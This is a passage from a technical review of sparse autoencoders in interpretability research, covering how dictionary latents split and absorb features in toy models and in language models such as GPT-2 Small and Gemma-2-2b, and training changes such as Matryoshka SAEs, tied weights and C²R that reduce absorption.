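If a feature is any direction along which the data vary, then every direction of isotropic noise is a feature, even though the noise varies equally in all directions and no set of axes describes it better than another. Two dictionaries could reconstruct this noise equally well with entirely different latents, and neither set would correspond to a real distinction in the data.

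Another option is to treat each cloud as a single concept with many dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that an autoencoder must split a multi-dimensional feature to reach a low reconstruction error when it can activate fewer latents at once than the feature has dimensions. An L1 penalty sets no fixed limit on active latents, but it creates a similar shortage here. In the random dictionary at $\beta = 0.1$, about 17 latents fire on an input that varies in 100 dimensions. On this view, the extra latents reflect a real property of the data, its number of dimensions, but not a set of subcategories.

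Language-model activations may contain less of this unstructured variation than the toy data. Shi and colleagues describe a control in which Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small's activations and on Gaussian noise of the same dimension. Reconstruction error fell with width on both, with an exponent of about $-0.26$ on the activations and $-0.04$ on the noise. Doubling the width would lower the part of the error that follows this trend by about 16% on the activations and 3% on the noise. A wider dictionary therefore reconstructs even pure noise slightly better, but noise alone does not explain how quickly reconstruction improves with width on real activations.

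### How far does the result extend?

Makelov and colleagues claim that a suitable random dictionary exists for any L1 coefficient $\lambda$, but their experiment supports this only for 1,000 latents and $\lambda$ up to about 7. Shi and colleagues include this limit when they state the result.

Part of the wider claim follows from the dictionary with noise latents, since for any $\lambda$ some larger dictionary has a lower loss than the pair. But that dictionary is not random, and its advantage soon becomes negligible. By a rough estimate, 1,000 random latents would stop beating the pair at a $\lambda$ of about 9, where either dictionary lowers the loss of 104 by only about 0.001. With more latents, a random dictionary might still beat the pair at stronger penalties. In practice, the comparison matters most at weaker penalties, where the latents fire often enough to be useful.

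### The order of two names in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues built the toy model to reproduce something they had seen in GPT-2 Small, where they had trained autoencoders on the same attention head and kind of sentences as in their work on feature occlusion. The name to predict comes first in some sentences and second in others, so the order of the names is a binary attribute that two latents should be enough to represent.

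The model's activations do allow such a compact description. The researchers calculated an average vector for each order, as they had for the names. The sum of the overall average, one order vector and two name vectors approximated the activations well. Across the parts of the model they edited, swapping one order vector for the other gave the same prediction as a real change of order in more than 80% of cases. The head relies mainly on order to tell the two names apart.

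The autoencoders instead over-split the order into ten or more latents, each for a small group of sentences that shared the same order but no other clear meaning. They did this even though some of those latents could have represented other attributes, such as the repeated names that had no latent.

The Gaussian model suggests how a dictionary could gain from such a division, but the names that vary within each order are meaningful, unlike isotropic noise. A latent for one order and a group of names could reconstruct the order and whatever those names' vectors share, much as a composed latent represents two features. The groups might then reflect real structure that is hard for a person to recognize. Makelov and colleagues allow for this, noting that the binary attribute may not belong to the best sparse description of the activations.

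The split latents still carry usable information about the order. The researchers could edit the order by changing a handful of latents chosen separately for each sentence, though the averaged vectors required only a single swap. Autoencoders with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values did much worse at editing, so the trained directions must contain useful structure. In the Gaussian model, by contrast, random directions were enough to beat the pair.

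### Is the division just overfitting?

The autoencoders could have memorized groups of sentences that appeared in the training set by chance. That set usually had 20,000 examples, while the names and their order allow about 93,000 combinations. A dictionary with 1,024 latents could lower its training loss by fitting such groups.

Makelov and colleagues checked this by comparing autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points, and then autoencoders trained on different datasets. In both cases, the order latents resembled each other more than chance would predict. The researchers conclude that randomness in the training or the data cannot be the only cause of the over-splitting.

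That conclusion is reasonable, but the checks are weaker evidence that the particular groups are real. All latents for the same order should share some of that order's direction, and they fire only on sentences with that order. They could therefore resemble each other more than unrelated latents do, even if each run divided the sentences arbitrarily. The researchers do not say how they measured similarity or what chance level they used. A stricter check would compare latents only with others for the same order and test whether the same small groups of sentences reappear.

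Even groups that reappear might make no difference to the language model. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the split latents have distinct causal roles. One could test this by replacing an active order latent with another for the same order, matching the strength of the order signal, and checking whether the head's attention changes. If it did not, the head would not be using the distinction between the two latents.

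## Do language-model dictionaries split where the toy accounts predict?

The order of two names in GPT-2 Small is a single attribute in a single attention head. A wider test of the toy accounts needs concepts whose presence researchers can check on every input, and dictionaries that differ in width and sparsity. For such a comparison, the earlier cost calculations predict that:

- absorption increases with width;
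- absorption and splitting increase as L0 falls;
- absorption appears where one concept implies another;
- common concepts divide before rare ones.

The evidence from trained language models is strongest for sparsity, reasonable for width and hierarchy, and weakest for frequency.

### Spelling as an answer key

Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word as their test case. Gemma-2-2b can name it reliably when the prompt includes a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T". Every word has one correct answer. The word "short" always starts with S, so "starts with S" and "short" are a perfect example of a parent feature and its child.

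For each letter, the researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier based on one direction in the activations, using the activation vector at each word's token. They used 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. The probes showed that the activations contain the first letter in a simple form, and they provided a direction for each letter to compare with the latents.

For each probe, the researchers then looked in the Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the latent with the best-matching encoder row. Most letters had one or two clear candidates, but these latents classified words less well than the probes in every dictionary. At low L0, they rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many words. Higher L0 reduced the misses but increased the wrong firings.

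Absorption would produce missed words at low L0. But a strict limit on active latents could also switch off a letter's latent simply because it was firing weakly. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what represents the letter when its latent is inactive.

### The S latent that misses "short"

In a layer 3 dictionary with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, one latent detected words starting with S (F1 score 0.81). It fired on most S words but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. A second latent fired on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

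To test whether the model used this contribution, the researchers set one latent at a time to zero and measured how much the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the others. They added the dictionary's reconstruction error back so that inserting the autoencoder did not itself change the model's answers. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered the relative score by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they removed only the S component from the "short" latent's direction and repeated the test, the latent no longer had a significant effect.

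This closely matches the toy model of absorption, and it shows that the language model relies on the absorbed component. But the real latent is more complicated, since a similarity of 0.12 means that the S direction accounts for only about 1.4% of the squared length of the "short" direction. A latent for a word presumably combines many properties that always accompany the word, and its first letter is only one of them.

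### Telling a split from an absorption

The researchers detected splitting with a *k-sparse probe*, a classifier that can use only $k$ latents. If allowing one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of a split. In one layer 0 dictionary, the letter L had separate latents for uppercase and lowercase. Adding the second raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent raised it by less than 0.01.

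To measure absorption, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's split latents fired. They counted such a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on the model's answer met two conditions:

1. Its cosine similarity with the probe was above 0.025.
2. Its effect was at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent.

The *absorption rate* is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

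Whether this method counts a latent as a split or an absorption depends partly on how many of the letter's words the latent covers. Suppose the latents found so far never fire on a wrong letter and miss a fraction $r$ of the letter's words. Adding a latent that covers exactly those missed words raises F1 by $r/(2-r)$, which exceeds 0.03 only if $r$ is at least about 6%. A latent for a single word usually covers far less than that. A letter divided among a hundred word latents could therefore have a high absorption rate but no measured split.

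Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting in which the old latent becomes a category for everything the narrower latents don't cover. He also notes exceptions to his result that the latents of an optimal dictionary never fire together. For example, a latent for French loan words fires widely on French text, including whenever a latent for a particular grammatical word fires.

Measured split counts are low. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of a model's personas, cites averages of about 1.5 to 3 latents per concept from work on Gemma Scope and SAEBench, a standard set of autoencoder tests. These counts come from k-sparse probing, which may miss many narrow latents.

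### How width and L0 change the result

Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. Splitting also increased as L0 fell. Absorption rates showed no clear pattern across layers.

The researchers found absorption in L1 autoencoders for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B and in TopK autoencoders for Llama, as well as in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU autoencoders.

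An editing experiment supports the result for width. The researchers turned off the latent for a word's real first letter and turned on the latent for a randomly chosen letter, then checked whether the model's answer changed. The edit worked better in narrower dictionaries. It completely changed the answer for some words and had no effect on others, as we would expect if other latents carried the letter for only some words.

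However, this comparison covers only two widths, and using the same L0 for both does not fully isolate the effect of width. A wider dictionary may need a higher L0, as the earlier toy model with 25 and 50 latents showed, so an L0 that is adequate for 16,000 latents can be too low for 65,000. Having too few active latents could therefore explain part of the increase in absorption with width.

The study also does not identify one best L0. Letter latents had their highest average F1 at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Chanin and colleagues warn against reading an optimum from these averages because the best L0 differs between letters. The later work on choosing L0 found that probing worked best near 200 in the same model, but it used different dictionaries and more than 100 tasks. A higher L0 can also reduce absorption while making a single latent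 fire on too many wrong words.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that a parent latent lost as the dictionary grew will return at a still larger width if the sparsity is suitable. Dorrell's theory implies that the parent should not return in an optimal dictionary. Comparing dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents cannot distinguish between these predictions, because the parent might return only in a much larger dictionary.

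### What the absorption rate leaves out

Chanin and colleagues chose their thresholds by inspecting examples. They judged that any F1 threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 would work well, as would any required lead over the next latent from 0.5 to 3.0. The trends are therefore probably more reliable than the exact rates.

The rate can also undercount absorption. It counts only cases where the letter's latents are completely off and a single other latent dominates, so it misses those where absorption is spread across several latents or the main latent still fires weakly. In the toy models, an L1 penalty often produced this weak firing, while an L0 penalty did not encourage it. The measure could therefore make L1 autoencoders look less affected than JumpReLU ones even if they absorbed just as much.

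The measure stops working after layer 17. By then, Gemma has already moved information about the first letter from the word's position to the position where it predicts the answer, so changing the latents at the word's position has little effect. Absorption may continue in later layers, but this test cannot detect it.

"Starts with S" also may not be a single concept for the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of inputs. By this definition, a latent that fires on every S word except "short" has learned a concept, though not one people have a name for. The ablation result partly answers this objection, because it shows that the model uses the S direction in "short" to name the same letter. But it does not show that every dictionary should have a latent for that letter.

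Spelling is also an unusually strict hierarchy. *HiPACE* tests looser ones in Pythia-160m, a small language model, using families of nouns such as "fruit" and its members. It gives a formula for the threshold at which one shared latent gives a lower training loss than several. If the formula describes real dictionaries, families with a lower threshold should have decoder directions that match the shared direction relatively better.

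The researchers chose their measures on 50 families and then tested them on new families. The rank correlation with the prediction was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, negative as the theory predicts. Groups of unrelated nouns did not reproduce these correlations. But the pattern was absent at layer 3, and layers 6 and 11 used different definitions of the shared direction. The researchers also did not match families for word frequency, so frequent members may have had latents for reasons unrelated to hierarchy. The results support a link between hierarchy and the choice of directions, but the researchers did not test whether parent latents stop activating.

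### Moving latents between dictionaries

The spelling study starts with a known concept and looks for its latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues instead start with the latents and use a method they call *stitching* to examine what a larger dictionary adds to a smaller one.

A researcher can add the contribution of a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller autoencoder's reconstruction. If the reconstruction improves, the latent supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary probably already represents that information, which is now counted twice. The researcher can then swap latents instead of adding one, as in the earlier comparison of GPT-2 small dictionaries.

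Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers used the similarity of decoder directions as a shortcut. In GPT-2 small, they classified a latent as *novel* if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and as a *reconstruction latent* otherwise. For Gemma 2 2B, they used a threshold of 0.4.

One novel latent in the 1,536-latent dictionary responded to "make sure". The nearest directions in the 768-latent dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent was active than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing information about these inputs, and splitting its existing latents more finely would not obviously supply it.

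The first doubling in width, from 768 to 1,536 latents, produced 657 latents without a close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. The other 879 resembled latents it already had. Since the smaller dictionary had only 768 latents, at least 111 of the 879 must be additional versions of existing directions. By this count, most of the added latents represented new information, and only some came from splitting or composition. This is compatible with the ranking of possible uses for a latent, in which splitting competes with representing missing concepts.

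The count depends on the similarity threshold, which is 0.7. In the earlier example of a concept with two variants, a fine latent has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$ with the broad one. This is 0.89 at $c = 0.5$ but falls below 0.7 once $c$ exceeds about 1.02, so the method would classify a fine latent for a very distinct variant as novel. A latent composed of two equal, perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 with each, just above the threshold. With three such features, the similarity is 0.58, and the latent would count as novel even if the smaller dictionary already had all three. The researchers reduced this problem by checking the threshold against the actual change in error, but the two tended to agree but did not always do so.

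The larger dictionaries provide a further clue. The researchers trained eight of them, with up to 98,304 latents, using the same sparsity coefficient throughout.

| Latents | Active latents (L0) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

From 6,144 latents onward, L0 hardly changed while the error continued to fall. If the additional latents had only represented rare concepts that were missing before, L0 should have kept rising slightly. Stitching, which the researchers tested at widths up to 12,288, offers an explanation for that range. Adding novel latents increased L0, and swapping in finer or composed latents reduced it again.

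### Taking latents apart

To find out whether some reconstruction latents were compositions, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 small dictionary instead of on the language model's activations. It learned 2,304 directions, called *meta-latents*, and rebuilt each decoder direction from an average of four of them.

The parts of a latent often made sense. A latent for Albert Einstein had parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of a latent for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Absorption predicts the spelling parts, since a latent for a specific word should take in the direction for its first letter. In a broader test, GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's parts and asked to pick the matching latent from five options.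 It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such a dictionary and retraining the encoder made reconstruction only slightly worse. Many latents in a wide dictionary can therefore be described partly as sums of latents from a narrow one.

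The decomposition is only partial, as the meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. That is still far more than we would expect from unrelated directions. By a rough estimate, the best four of 2,304 random directions would account for about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, and training would raise this somewhat. The unexplained variance, almost half of the total, could be noise, parts too rare to receive a meta-latent, or information specific to Einstein or rugby that is not a combination of broader concepts.

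Even a complete decomposition would not prove that the sparsity penalty had combined separate features. When $c = 0.5$, the shared direction $g$ makes up 80% of the squared length of each of the two fine latents, $g + cu$ and $g - cu$. A meta-SAE would therefore probably find $g$ whether the language model represents it as a separate concept or simply represents two related concepts in similar directions. The model may also have a dedicated direction for Einstein near those for science and Germany.

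One could distinguish these cases by varying the sparsity penalty at a fixed width and checking whether latents with several parts become more common. One could also test whether the language model responds to the Einstein direction differently from the sum of its parts. The published experiments show that the directions share structure, which the composition account requires, but they don't show what caused that structure. They also cover only two fairly small language models.

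### Does frequency decide what splits?

In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues linked a concept's frequency to whether it had any latent, but not to when that latent split. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) gives more direct evidence on splitting, from individual tokens and short token sequences. It reports that the most common tokens each have their own latent, while less common ones share latents. Autoencoders also reconstructed frequent sequences more accurately and with fewer active latents.

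Both findings fit the toy accounts. A latent dedicated to a common token is useful more often, and it can include properties that would otherwise need their own latents. But the language model may also represent common sequences more simply, in which case they would need fewer latents even if frequency had no effect on how the dictionary was divided.

The spelling study contains a similar hint. For rare letters such as Z, latents classified words best at the lowest L0, while for many other letters the best L0 was around 30 to 50. This may be because few Z words are common enough to have latents that could absorb the letter. Chanin and colleagues did not test this explanation, and absorption rates varied widely between letters and dictionaries.

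### Synthetic data on a realistic scale

Synthetic data can separate these influences, though most toy models have only a few features. *SynthSAEBench* provides a much larger model, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features' base firing rates range from 0.05% to 40% and are distributed similarly to word frequencies. About two-thirds of the features form 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and only one child can fire at a time. The benchmark also includes correlations between features outside the trees. On average, 34 features fire at once.

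The researchers recommend training dictionaries with only 4,096 latents, because language models probably have more features than their dictionaries have latents. The best autoencoder they tested recovered the features with an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for supervised probes on the 4,096 most common features. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer cases but fire wrongly more often, as in the Gemma spelling study. A similar gap between latents and probes appears when every feature is a simple direction, so the gap in Gemma does not require any unusual form of representation.

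When the researchers strengthened the correlations, reconstruction improved but F1 fell slightly. We would expect this if latents mixed features that fire together, and it agrees with the hedging found in narrow Gemma dictionaries. The researchers also varied firing rates and tree depth, and the ranking of the autoencoder designs stayed broadly the same.

These experiments were designed to compare autoencoders, so their scores are averages over a whole dictionary and do not show which features split first. One measure, *uniqueness*, falls when several latents have the same best-matching feature, but it does not relate those cases to the feature's frequency or place in a tree. The benchmark contains all the information needed to relate them.

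In the standard benchmark, a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's by design, which keeps the ratio between them more stable. As calculated earlier, a stable ratio lowers the loss from representing both with one latent. The benchmark may therefore produce more absorption than a language model in which the two strengths vary independently.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used the same synthetic features to check several language-model tests against the truth. He left out the absorption measure because it diagnoses a specific failure rather than overall quality. Standard sparse probing with one latent was noisy, and two accuracies had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The spelling study's threshold for a split is similar in size, but it applies to the difference between F1 scores within a single analysis, where some of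 the noise may cancel out.

None of these studies isolates the effect of frequency or co-occurrence on splitting in a trained language model. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* varied co-occurrence directly, but with synthetic features and a different training algorithm. Researchers could test the effect of frequency without retraining the language model by removing most occurrences of "short" from the autoencoder's training data, training a new dictionary of the same width and L0, and checking whether the S latent now fires on "short". The toy accounts predict that it should, because the word would then be too rare to justify a latent that could absorb the letter.

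## What happens to splitting when the training objective is changed?

Another way to test whether broad latents disappear because their disappearance lowers the loss is to train the autoencoder on the same activations with a different objective. If this explanation is right, a loss that penalizes the disappearance should produce different latents. Getting the broad latents back would be only partial evidence for the explanation, since a strong new loss term could outweigh almost any other cause. But if the new term targeted the right incentive and the latents didn't change, that would be strong evidence against it.

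### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires a latent whose encoder row and decoder direction differ. In the construction by Chanin and colleagues, the parent latent's encoder row becomes $f_1 - f_2$ while its decoder direction stays at $f_1$. Tied weights rule this out by forcing the two to be equal. A tied latent along $f_1$ receives an input of 1 whether or not the child feature is present, so no offset can make it fire for the parent alone and stay off when the child is also present.

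In the toy models where absorption had appeared, tying the weights let the autoencoder recover every feature, even when ten features had to overlap in nine dimensions.

Tying changes neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty, only the set of encoders that training can reach. Some incentive to merge therefore remains. Suppose we rotate two tied, perpendicular latents by an angle $\theta$ away from the true features:

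$$d_1 = \cos\theta\, f_1 - \sin\theta\, f_2, \qquad d_2 = \sin\theta\, f_1 + \cos\theta\, f_2.$$

Up to 45 degrees, the reconstruction stays exact, apart from the usual small shortfall. If the parent fires alone with probability $p_{10}$ and with the child with probability $p_{11}$, the expected sum of activations is

$$p_{10}(\cos\theta + \sin\theta) + 2p_{11}\cos\theta.$$

This sum rises at first, so the downhill path to absorption is gone. At 45 degrees it equals $\sqrt{2}(p_{10}+p_{11})$. With the toy model's rates of 20% and 5%, the sum is 0.354, compared with 0.30 for the correct latents. But if the parent fires alone less than about 1.4 times as often as it fires with the child, the rotated pair has the lower penalty. Tying may therefore fail for a child that usually accompanies its parent, although a run that started near the correct latents would first have to increase the penalty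 to reach the rotated pair.

Tying makes similar latents harder to keep apart, so it discourages a clean split even when the two variants are real. The two fine latents for $g + cu$ and $g - cu$ relied on encoder rows tilted away from each other. A tied dictionary could instead place two perpendicular latents 45 degrees either side of $g$. Each would fire strongly on one variant and weakly on the other. At $c = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this pair has a loss of 0.136, compared with 0.109 for the untied fine pair.

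*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives evidence that encoder and decoder directions do differ in trained autoencoders. The more a latent's decoder direction resembled another latent's, the less that direction resembled the latent's own encoder row. In the toy model with overlapping features, the tied autoencoder no longer reached zero reconstruction error.

It is hard to guess how much a language-model dictionary would lose if its encoder and decoder were tied. For the Pythia-160m latents that responded most often to 50 families of nouns, *HiPACE* reports a median cosine similarity of 0.94 between encoder row and decoder direction, compared with 0.5 in the replication of Bricken and colleagues' work. The evidence that tying removes absorption comes only from toy data. We should not expect tying to help with hedging, because hedging changes the encoder and decoder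 in the same way.

### Making a few latents do the whole job

A *Matryoshka* autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls, changes the reconstruction term. It puts its latents in a fixed order and divides them into nested groups: the first $m_1$ latents, the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each group has to reconstruct the input without help from the latents outside it. With an L1 penalty, the loss is

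$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \beta_m\left(\|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f_{1:m}\|_1\right),$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. In the original design every weight $\beta_m$ is 1. Versions with BatchTopK drop the penalty term.

The concept with two variants shows why this protects a broad latent. Suppose the inner group has room for one latent and the full dictionary has room for three. At $c = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the losses are as follows.

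| Dictionary | Inner latent alone | Full dictionary | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad latent inside, two details outside | 0.348 | 0.145 | 0.493 |
| One fine latent inside, the other outside | 0.680 | 0.109 | 0.789 |

The fine pair still has the lower loss in the full dictionary. In the inner group, the broad latent has the lower loss, because a single fine latent reconstructs nothing when the other variant appears. The broad latent has the lower combined loss when the inner group's weight is above about 0.11.

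The same obstacle applies to absorption. If the parent's latent doesn't fire when the child does, the full dictionary's loss falls by 0.056 on each joint firing, but the inner group's loss rises by about 0.90.

The protection depends on the inner group being too small to hold both fine latents. If both fit, they would give the lower loss at both levels, and the concept could split within the inner group.

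*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* first tested the design on a toy tree of 20 features. In an ordinary autoencoder with 20 latents, parent latents turned off when their children fired. In the Matryoshka version, the parents stayed on and the learned directions were nearly correct. The next test used a four-layer language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on Lily and Sue, which had their own latents. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had both latents for the specific names and a general latent that still fired on them.

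The most useful comparison used Gemma-2-2b and dictionaries of 65,536 latents trained on the same data in the same order. The smallest Matryoshka group had 2,048 latents. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. It used an average of one latent per letter instead of three. The language model, dictionary size and number of active latents were the same, so the difference must come from the loss. The activations evidently contain enough information to support a general letter latent, but training with the ordinary loss does not preserve it.

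The Matryoshka dictionary explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the ordinary one. We should expect this kind of gap if splitting and absorption help a dictionary reconstruct more with the same number of latents. The Matryoshka dictionary also took about 50% longer to train.

### Small groups hedge

An inner group is a narrow dictionary, so its latents mix in parts of correlated features (hedging). Later latents can correct the full reconstruction, but the inner group is also trained to reconstruct the input without them.

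*Feature Hedging* points out that hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts some. Lowering the weight $\beta$ of the inner group might therefore make the two errors cancel.

The researchers tried this on a parent that fired on 25% of inputs and three children that each fired on 15% of the parent's appearances. The inner group held only the parent's latent. They started training from the correct solution to see which way each loss would pull it:

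- With no weight on the inner group, the parent's latent showed absorption.
- When only the inner group's loss could shape the parent's latent, it took in parts of all three children.
- At $\beta = 0.25$ the two effects roughly cancelled, and the latents were nearly correct.

They then made the children appear at different rates, in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's appearances. The best single weight was now about 0.17, but it no longer suited every child, as the parent's latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child and showed slight absorption of the rarest. The best weight probably also depends on the sparsity penalty, since a stronger penalty increases absorption but hardly affects hedging between a parent and its child.

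For Gemma-2-2b, the researchers trained Matryoshka dictionaries with groups of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. They gave the full dictionary's loss a weight of 1 and multiplied that weight by a constant for each successively smaller nested dictionary. A constant of 0 gives an ordinary autoencoder, and a constant of 1 gives the original Matryoshka design. They trained ten runs at each setting.

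A constant of about 0.75, which gives the smallest group a weight of 0.32, kept absorption low and did better than either extreme on three measures: the number of latents per letter, the accuracy of classifiers that use a few latents, and *targeted probe perturbation*. In that test, researchers remove the latents for one class and check whether only the classifier for that class loses accuracy.

A fourth test, *spurious correlation removal*, favored higher constants. It measures whether removing a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on, for example, gender when it should be identifying a profession. The researchers expected the two removal tests to agree and could not explain why they did not. The language-model results therefore support a compromise between the levels, but none of these tests measures hedging directly, so they do not show that reduced hedging caused the better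 scores.

### Charging for activity across a batch

Jin and colleagues keep the reconstruction term unchanged and add a second penalty, cross-sample consistency regularization (C²R). They argue that L1 and TopK cause splitting and absorption because they are applied to each input separately. Neither rewards using the same latent for the same concept on different inputs.

Their proof extends the earlier comparison of separate and merged latents to partial merging. On inputs with both components, a share $\alpha$ of the first component moves into the second latent. The activations change from $z_1$ and $z_2$ to $(1-\alpha)z_1$ and $\sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2}$. Their sum is smaller for every $\alpha$ above zero, so the move lowers the L1 penalty.

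As before, this holds only if $z_1$ and $z_2$ keep a fixed ratio, so that reconstruction stays equally good. The result for TopK is also narrower than the lemma's wording suggests. Partial absorption leaves two latents active, so absorption frees a TopK slot only when the first latent switches off completely, at $\alpha = 1$.

The new penalty is based on each latent's *batch norm* (as labeled in the table below), the square root of the sum of its squared activations over all inputs in a batch. Because of the square root, extra activity adds less to the norm of a latent that is already very active than to that of a less active one. Moving the parent's activity into a rare child's latent should therefore result in a higher penalty than leaving it where it is.

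We can check this with 100 inputs from the earlier toy model. The parent fires alone on 20 of them and together with the child on 5, and both features have strength 1. The last column is the sum of the norms multiplied by the squared cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, as in the full method.

| Latents | Sum of activations | Parent's norm | Child's norm | Sum of norms | Weighted by similarity |
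|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ($\alpha = 0$) | 30.0 | 5.00 | 2.24 | 7.24 | 0 |
| Partly absorbed ($\alpha = 1/3$) | 28.6 | 4.71 | 2.36 | 7.07 | 0.71 |
| Fully absorbed ($\alpha = 1$) | 27.1 | 4.47 | 3.16 | 7.63 | 3.82 |

L1 prefers full absorption, and the sum of norms prefers separate latents to full absorption. But the sum of norms is lowest in between. Let $A$ be the total squared activation of the parent's latent on inputs without the child, and $B$ the total squared activation of the child's own component. Jin and colleagues show that the sum rises with $\alpha$ only when

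$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{A/B} + 1}.$$

Below that value, a little more absorption lowers the sum. If $B$ is larger than $A$, as when a child is usually present when its parent is, full absorption even gives a lower sum than separate latents.

Jin and colleagues tested the condition on 4,555 absorbed pairs in their Gemma-2-2b dictionaries, and 88.1% met it. The median ratio of $A$ to $B$ was about 82, and at that ratio an $\alpha$ of about 0.10 minimizes the sum of norms. For most pairs, then, the batch norms discourage the absorption that is present but would not remove all of it.

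The full method's penalty also depends on how similar the latents' decoder directions are. It pairs each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar and weights the pair's norms by the squared similarity, so the penalty is zero when the directions are perpendicular, whatever the norms. In the toy example, this weighting makes the separate latents the best choice. The proof about batch norms therefore explains only part of how the method works, and penalizing similar directions alone might achieve much of the same effect.

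### What C²R changed

Jin and colleagues' experiments include a comparison with OrtSAE, a method that penalizes similar decoder directions regardless of activity. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2b at an L0 of 100, with five runs per method. The *KL score* measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than setting the activations to zero.

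| Method | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Similarity to nearest latent | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.099 | 0.963 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.187 | 0.960 |

C²R cut absorption by about two-thirds with no measurable loss of reconstruction quality. OrtSAE achieved most of that reduction too, and the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap. The batch norms may add to the reduction, but these runs do not clearly show that they do. Matryoshka had the least absorption but reconstructed slightly worse.

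The result for splitting is weak. The task has 26 letters, so an average of 1.10 latents per letter means only two or three extra latents in total, which leaves little to improve. Both C²R and OrtSAE directly penalize similarity between latents, so the lower similarity is not independent evidence either.

Varying the new penalty's coefficient gives better evidence that the incentive matters. As the coefficient rose from 0.1 to 10, absorption fell steadily from 0.193 to 0.043. Reconstruction was stable up to a coefficient of 5 and worsened at 10. In Llama-3-8B, the method reduced absorption from 0.147 to 0.041. In Qwen3-8B, absorption was already below 0.01, so an explanation based on the incentive must still account for why some dictionaries absorb so little without any intervention.

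C²R risks penalizing real distinctions because it treats similarity as a sign of redundancy. Two fine latents for real variants can have similar directions because the model represents the variants that way. At $c = 0.5$ their similarity is 0.6, so the method would weight their norms by 0.36 and push the directions apart. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may suppress distinct features whose directions partly align. When they applied the penalty to all pairs instead of only nearest neighbors, absorption fell further, to 0.026, but the KL score dropped to 0.944.

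### Penalizing directions that other directions can rebuild

The last change targets composed latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues had trained a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of a finished dictionary. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) builds on this by training the meta-SAE and the main autoencoder together and penalizing the main autoencoder for every direction that the meta-SAE can rebuild.

If $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's approximation of decoder direction $d_i$, the charge for latent $i$ is

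$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

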